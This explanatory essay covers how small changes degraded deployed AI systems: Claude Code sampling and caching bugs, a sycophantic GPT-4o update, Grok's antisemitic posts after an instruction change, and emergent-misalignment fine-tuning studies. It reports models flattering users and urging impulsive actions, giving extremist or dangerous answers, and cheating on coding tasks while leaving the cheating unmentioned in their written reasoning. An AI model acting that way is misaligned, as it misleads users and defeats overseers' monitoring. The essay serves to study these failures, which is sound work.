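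About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous one. The overall rate was therefore a poor guide to any one user's experience. If 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and all of one person's messages go to the same server, an error rate of 0.8% means eight people have all 50 messages misrouted and the other 992 have none. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, which reached all of its own platforms by 16 September.

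The stray characters came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. The setting affected the larger models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled it back.

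### How the likeliest word disappeared

The remaining fault, like the Patriot battery's, involved rounding, though rounding turned out to be only part of the problem.

Claude's sampling program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, which excludes nonsensical tokens at the bottom of the list. It then picks one of the remaining tokens at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. The model is too large for one chip, so finding the most likely tokens requires coordination among many chips.

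In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most likely token on TPUs when the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of token is, was zero. At that setting, the program should always have picked the most likely token. The engineers added a workaround.

This happened because different steps rounded numbers differently. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers because the chip is built for those. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4125. The nearest value this 16-bit format can hold is about 0.4121. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4125 and another searches the rounded values for a token with at least that probability, the search finds none.

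On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released a rewritten sampling program that dealt with the rounding. The engineers believed they had removed the cause, so they also removed the December workaround. But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter, but a compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token.

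Suppose the model gives "Paris" a 97% probability after "The capital of France is". If the program leaves out "Paris", it has to pick from the tokens that share the other 3%.

The fault appeared only in certain models, and it depended on how many requests were processed together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in its small model, Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the problem there. They then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

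In effect, the approximate method had come to depend on the December workaround, though nobody had planned or documented this.

### Why the complaints did not settle it

Anthropic normally runs new versions through benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), has engineers try them, and releases them to a small group first (a canary release). These checks did not reveal the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with a standard load-balancing change made that day.

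Even if Anthropic had sent 1,000 test questions through the live service in early August, the routing error would have affected only about eight of them. Tests that bypass the live routing can't detect a routing error. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems and to develop more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

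InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could compare the approximate method with an exact one and fail whenever the most likely token was missing, even if the answers still looked good. But it would have to run under the conditions that triggered the fault, which were hard to find.

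### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next episode concerned Claude Code itself, which reads files, edits them and runs commands in a long series of steps called tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Released | Reversed or repaired | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
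| Bug that kept erasing earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

At high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default and announced the change inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. In April the company reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

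The tests had measured this regression as a small loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. A small average loss can also hide a larger one on the hardest tasks, which some of the angriest users were working on.

A bug erased the model's reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the stored conversation, so that at each step the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. To save work, the servers hold the processed conversation in a temporary store, or cache, and clear it after a period without use. If a user came back after more than an hour, the servers had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic tried to reduce that work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

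Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing the cache properly. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The instruction allowed no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One test showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

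A fall on one test out of many is less likely to be chance when two models show it. The fall also has a plausible cause. The text between tool calls becomes part of the conversation, so a plan or doubt the model writes there can guide its next step. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems. The test measured only quality, but small changes can also affect safety.

### Why tests and staff use failed again

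The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, whereas benchmark tasks normally run without a break. Many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. In a later trial, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

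The safeguards Anthropic promised in 2025 were mainly for the servers and the models running on them. In 2026 both were working normally, so a test of the servers would have found nothing wrong. Developers who used the models directly, rather than through Claude Code, were unaffected.

Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also said it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and restrict instructions written for one model to that model. If a change might reduce quality, Anthropic will observe it for longer and release it gradually.

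The length limit may not have been completely removed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites a Reddit user who still found instructions in the system prompt to keep responses brief after the announced reversal.

### What users measured

VentureBeat (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 stored Claude Code sessions on 2 April 2026, three weeks before Anthropic's account. A text with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), states that Claude wrote it from the user's data. The analysis counted how many files Claude read for each edit and how often it edited a file it had not recently read.

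| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits without a recent reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 34% |

Most of the decline came before the first change Anthropic lists. The ratio was already 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the company lowered the default effort.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny and pointed to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default for Opus 4.6 on 9 February. He said it generally worked better than a fixed allowance. But he later examined sessions from a user who had chosen high effort, and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts and was correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply.

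Adaptive thinking could therefore be another cause, which Anthropic didn't mention in its April account. It would also help explain a complaint quoted in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to the maximum, so the lower default can't have been the reason. The reasoning bug might have been the reason, since it was active during part of the two weeks he described.

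However, the session data come from one heavy user, who in early March went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more. The counts imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the others. The ratio also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, before adaptive thinking arrived, so it can change a lot for other reasons. It measures how Claude worked and doesn't show whether the code was right.

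Benchmark results were even less conclusive. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test for made-up answers, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the tasks included in both, the score had dropped by about two points, which could easily be chance.

The research group Marginlab had been testing Claude Code every day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* says the 2025 faults prompted the project. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Marginlab's tracker still showed a normal status at about the time of Laurenzo's post. The lower default and the reasoning bug were both active by then, but coding tasks that run without a long pause would not have triggered the bug, and Anthropic's own tests had found only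 a slight loss from the lower default.

Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, gave a much larger figure, saying his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. His team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, so the number isn't comparable with the 3% figure from a single test. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also cites figures from the security company Veracode, but these compare different Claude models, not the same product before and after a change.

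Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, and *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reports that it denied lowering the default because of a shortage of computing power. But it was short of capacity. On 26 March, the day it released the faulty caching change, it also tightened usage limits at busy times "to manage growing demand". Less reasoning makes answers faster and uses less computing power, so outsiders can't tell from the change alone which of the two Anthropic wanted.

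### Similar faults at other companies

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several smaller causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it. When a conversation became too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and repeated summaries made Codex less accurate. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, so part of the decline came from how people used the product. A sampling bug had also made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

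The investigation missed another fault. On 1 October, OpenAI had released a version of Codex with a new security measure. As a side effect, commands that Codex ran could receive different settings from those in the user's own command window. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch (2026), an outside user, says he reported the cause on 8 January 2026 and the fault was fixed the next day. He explains that it produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in release versions on computers with certain configurations. OpenAI had moved all its staff to the public setup during the October investigation, much as Anthropic later planned to do, but the fault went undiagnosed for another two months. Having staff use the same software as customers may not reveal this kind of fault if their computers are different.

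Heavy use exposed a fault in the service run by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own account, describes garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models during coding work. Engineers could not reproduce it on an ordinary test system, but when they imitated the live service and raised the load, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 went wrong. The main cause was a timing fault in which servers could reuse part of the memory holding a conversation before earlier data had finished arriving there.

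Zhipu also found a way to catch such failures as they happened. To save time, its service drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model then accepts or rejects them. The model rejected unusually many drafted tokens when the stored conversation was corrupted, and accepted almost all of them when it was stuck in repetition. Zhipu now stops an answer if the acceptance figures go outside set limits.

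## How do small changes make a language model less safe?

The faults at Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu mostly wasted programmers' time. Similar changes can lead a chatbot to encourage a reckless decision, repeat extremist views or give a suicidal person a dangerous answer. Companies have admitted to such failures in live products after a model update or a change of instructions, and in very long conversations. The evidence that extra training on a narrow task can make a model harmful comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

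### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it, but the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

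The April update made the model itself more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of a user. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

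OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
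| 40% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The honest answer scores higher until user ratings make up a third of the total. Beyond that point, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

#### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

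OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of other users. This was weak evidence, because OpenAI's measures in such comparisons include thumbs-up clicks, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. People may also enjoy flattery at the time and later regret the decisions it encouraged. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

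Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Still, a person who has read many answers can notice a change that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

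The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality even when user comparisons look good, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

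The episode is strong evidence that a routine update can make a widely used model less safe while its test results look good. Readers can infer little from it about how much current models flatter users, because GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes it as less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

### Old instructions in Grok

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining the model. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the software around it. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company later found that this update had unexpectedly restored old instructions. The instructions were active for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic comments and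 invoked Hitler, and xAI paused its public replies on the evening of 8 July.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to take in the tone, context and language of a post and, in the full wording, to reflect these in the reply. That is harmless when the post is friendly, but when the post is extremist it amounts to an instruction to sound like an extremist. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and said it would publish Grok's new system prompt.

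xAI maintained that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. But the old instructions may not have been the whole cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training probably played a role. Since the two changes were similar and came within days of each other, we can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed. xAI could find out by giving Grok the same posts with each set of instructions in turn.

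A later experiment suggests that the effect of such instructions depends on the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a system prompt with the same wording as the lines xAI blamed. The ordinary model did not give harmful answers, but a version the researchers had trained on insecure code, under an instruction to be malicious, gave many. The researchers asked neutral questions, while Grok was replying to real posts, some of them extremist, so the experiment doesn't show that Grok's model was unusually easy to corrupt.

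A newer model may be better at resisting bad instructions, but it doesn't remove this risk, because the instructions come from outside it.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A language model's safeguards can weaken during a long conversation, even if nobody changes the product. In August 2025, after what it called "heartbreaking" cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many messages over a long period.

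OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did. A short test would not have revealed this weakness, just as it would not have revealed the Patriot battery's. The hundredth answer in a conversation depends on far more text than the first.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has since reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80% after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. That figure covers sensitive conversations in general, not long ones in particular.

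OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gave figures for long conversations. In tests that imitated high-risk situations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company also had a model write short notes about earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

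OpenAI published the improvements without the underlying rates. If safe responses rose by half, at most two thirds of the responses in the long self-harm conversations were safe before, because no rate can exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the limit is one half. The company chose difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary use may have been much higher.

These tests also measured a slightly different problem from the one OpenAI had described in 2025. They checked whether the model recognised that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request, whereas in the hotline example the model recognises the danger at the start and fails later. A more direct test would put the same request after 5 messages and after 500, and compare the answers. So there is good evidence that the weakness existed in a deployed product and that OpenAI has worked on it, but these figures don't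 show how much of it remains.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Companies often adapt a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

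The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or called for the eradication of humans. They called this "emergent misalignment". Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing the answers, because they were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a fairer estimate.

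Betley's team also trained two comparison models. One learned from the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly harmful in the original tests, so the insecure code could not be the whole cause. The researchers suggested that the implied intention matters, because someone who hides flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them to a teacher who asked.

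A team at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). One model, fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The team also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them give fewer.

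Wang and colleagues therefore think that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them and who also behaves badly on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero when the researchers blocked a related pattern throughout fine-tuning.

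### Which models are affected?

The effect is real but does not appear consistently across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, from different random starting points. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All 12 gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, though this is less surprising because the test included questions about safety and harm.

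In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early could prevent the problem and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after 8 of 40 steps, and its other answers were still about as safe as those of a version trained on secure code.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight newer open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour, from deception to discrimination. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. They found no clear link between score and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the pattern in models above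 200 billion.

The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, were the least affected. This is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual design, so the training may have had less effect on it. Gemma 4 had a low average score but scored 0.425 for deception. Each score is the increase after fine-tuning as a share of the largest increase possible. The models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the deception questions before fine-tuning, so a score of 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

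These experiments show that narrow training can make some models broadly harmful, but none tested the current flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The training data were also unusually bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, harmful answers appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. In a more realistic trial, they rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive but not broadly harmful.

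### Repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues gave a harmful fine-tuned model further training on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of harmful answers fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues found that a low rate like this can be misleading, because a model that seems repaired may still behave badly when a question resembles its bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

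They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the standard questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Harmful answers, plain question | Harmful answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
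| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who asked only plain questions would have concluded that the good examples had nearly solved the problem. Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.41% of the questions in Python format, which was still about ten times its rate on plain questions.

The same method exposed a weakness in one of Betley's original comparisons. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave almost no harmful answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the questions were presented as class material. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so stating a good purpose for the code seems to protect some models better than others.

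In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training directly against the model's written reasoning made that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to cheating became 61% less common, while the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

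## Why can a small change do so much damage?

A change can be small in the effort it takes, in how far a number moves or in how many cases differ afterwards, and a change that is small in one way can be large in another. An extra line in a chatbot's standing instructions, for example, takes a minute to write but becomes part of every request. If we measure a change by how far the data have moved, there is a mathematical limit on the average damage it can do.

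### A limit on the average loss

The measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between any event's probability in the old data and its probability in the new data. If 5% of patients used to be over 80 and now 12% are, the distance is at least 0.07, because the probability of some other event may have changed more. It is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the old and new data have no cases in common.

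Give each answer a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst result). As long as the system itself stays the same, its average loss can't change by more than the total variation distance. To prove this, let q(z) and p(z) be the old and new probabilities of a case z, meaning the inputs together with the correct answer, and let L(z) be the loss on that case. Then

new average − old average = sum over all z of L(z) × [p(z) − q(z)].

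We first drop the terms for every case that has become rarer. These terms are zero or negative, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. Replacing L(z) with 1 in the remaining terms cannot lower it either. The result is the new probability minus the old probability that a case is one of those that became more common. By definition, this difference is no larger than the distance. Swapping p and q gives the same limit for a fall in the average.

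*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) credits two papers by Ben-David and colleagues, from 2007 and 2010, with the first rigorous study of such limits. When the loss can be as high as M, *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) gives the limit as M times the distance. A distance of 0.001 can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of wrong answers. But if one wrong answer can cost $100 million, the same distance can add up to $100,000 to the average cost per case.

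A large rise in average loss therefore requires a large change in the data. If an unchanged system goes from 5% wrong answers to 30%, the distance between the old and new data is at least 0.25, and people overlooked the change. Chest X-rays from different hospitals look similar to most people, but the network trained to tell the hospitals apart almost never failed, so the distance between the hospitals' images was close to 1.

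The overlooked change may also be in the reference answers used to score a model. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They estimated how much of its loss of accuracy came from differences in the images, caused by different scanners, and how much from differences in how experts drew the reference outlines. When they tested the model against another expert's outlines, the experts' drawing habits contributed 7.4% and the images 1.6%. When they tested it on another hospital's scans, the images contributed 6.5% and the drawing habits 2.6%. The study had only 53 patients and the results varied widely, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

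Gradual changes add up too. If the data move by at most 0.01 a month, after two years they can be up to 0.24 from where they started, although no single month looked unusual. The underlying change in 50 years of US earnings data was slow, but Baranovski found that the best single predictor of pay switched once, from sex to education, in 1983.

The bound also shows that the average error rate can barely change when a system fails for a small group. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and then starts failing in every case for a group that makes up 1% of cases. The overall error rate rises only to 5.95%. Waymo's trouble with flooded roads and the misrouted Claude requests of early August 2025 were failures of this kind.

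A large distance can be harmless. If every blood-test result rises by a tiny amount, so that no new result exactly equals an earlier one, the distance is 1, but a sensible model's predictions will barely change. In *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) explain that the simple bound is too pessimistic because it allows for errors on any set of cases, and that it is hard to estimate from a limited sample. They tighten it by separating two sources of new errors. Cases that the system already got wrong can become more common, and cases that were absent from the old data can appear, in which the system might always be wrong.

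The bound doesn't cover regressions, because an update can make every answer wrong while the data stay the same. It also doesn't show how a particular change causes damage. Five mechanisms account for most of the cases in the earlier sections, and one failure can involve several of them.

### Hard limits in code

Ariane 5's number conversion worked as well for values just below its limit as it did for the number 3, so success near such a limit gives no warning that the limit is close.

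A limit can also turn a gradual error into a sudden failure. The Patriot's clock error grew steadily, but the radar either found the missile inside its range gate or lost it. Medical alarm thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose an alarm sounds at a score of 0.30, and 50 of 1,000 healthy patients score at least that much. If another 200 have scores between 0.25 and 0.30, raising every score by 0.05 increases the false alarms from 50 to 250. If only 10 patients are in that range, the same change adds 10. The damage depends on how many cases were already close to the limit, which people rarely check while the alarm is working well.

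### Shortcuts and underspecification

In a learned model, the limit may come from a rule that nobody programmed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have passed a test on similar pictures by using shape, size or position, and it used position. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

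*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well in testing but behave differently in use.

Two features are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a program tells cows from camels by adding up

score = (weight 1 × shape) + (weight 2 × background),

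where shape is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and background is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A score above 0.5 means "cow". In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The two features always agree, so training corrects both weights by the same amount and stops when they add up to 1. Any difference between them at the start is still there at the end.

| | Model A | Model B |
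|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights (shape, background) | 0.5, −0.3 | −0.2, 0.4 |
| Weights after training | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Cow on grass | 1.0 (cow) | 1.0 (cow) |
| Camel on sand | 0.0 (camel) | 0.0 (camel) |
| Cow on a beach | 0.9 (cow) | 0.2 (camel) |

Both models score perfectly on any test made up of cows on grass and camels on sand. The developers get one or the other depending on the random starting weights.

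Sometimes a shortcut predicts the right answer in the available data better than the feature the program is meant to use. If the program could recognise the shape correctly in 90% of photographs and the background matched the animal in 95%, it would get the highest test score by following the background. Every well-trained model would then share the flaw. If cows and camels later appeared equally often on grass and sand, accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, whereas a model that used shape would have stayed at 90%. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, because the worse model gets the higher test score, while in an underspecified problem good and bad models score equally well. The pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals had taken a shortcut that raises test scores.

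To find out how much chance matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger model trained on far more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but their accuracy still varied about nine times as much there as on ordinary images.

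The team found the same thing in a model for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions trained from different random starting points did about equally well on the four camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a fifth. These models date from 2020, so their accuracy is no guide to what current models can do. But any training process that evaluates models only on data like the training data provides no way to choose between rules that get the same score.

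Models much simpler than neural networks can also be underspecified. In the standard model of an epidemic, early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the daily transmission rate minus the daily recovery rate (1 divided by the number of days a person stays infectious). A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of versions whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Google Flu Trends had a similar weakness, because four winters of data were not enough to distinguish searches that followed flu from searches that followed the season.

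### Shared capacity that runs out

Imagine a help desk that can handle 100 requests an hour and takes them in order. If N requests are already there when a new one arrives, and each takes an average of 1/100 of an hour, the new one will be finished after (N + 1)/100 hours on average. The average number present also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request stays. Combining the two gives

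average time in the system = 1 ÷ (100 − arrivals per hour), in hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Average number present |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 |

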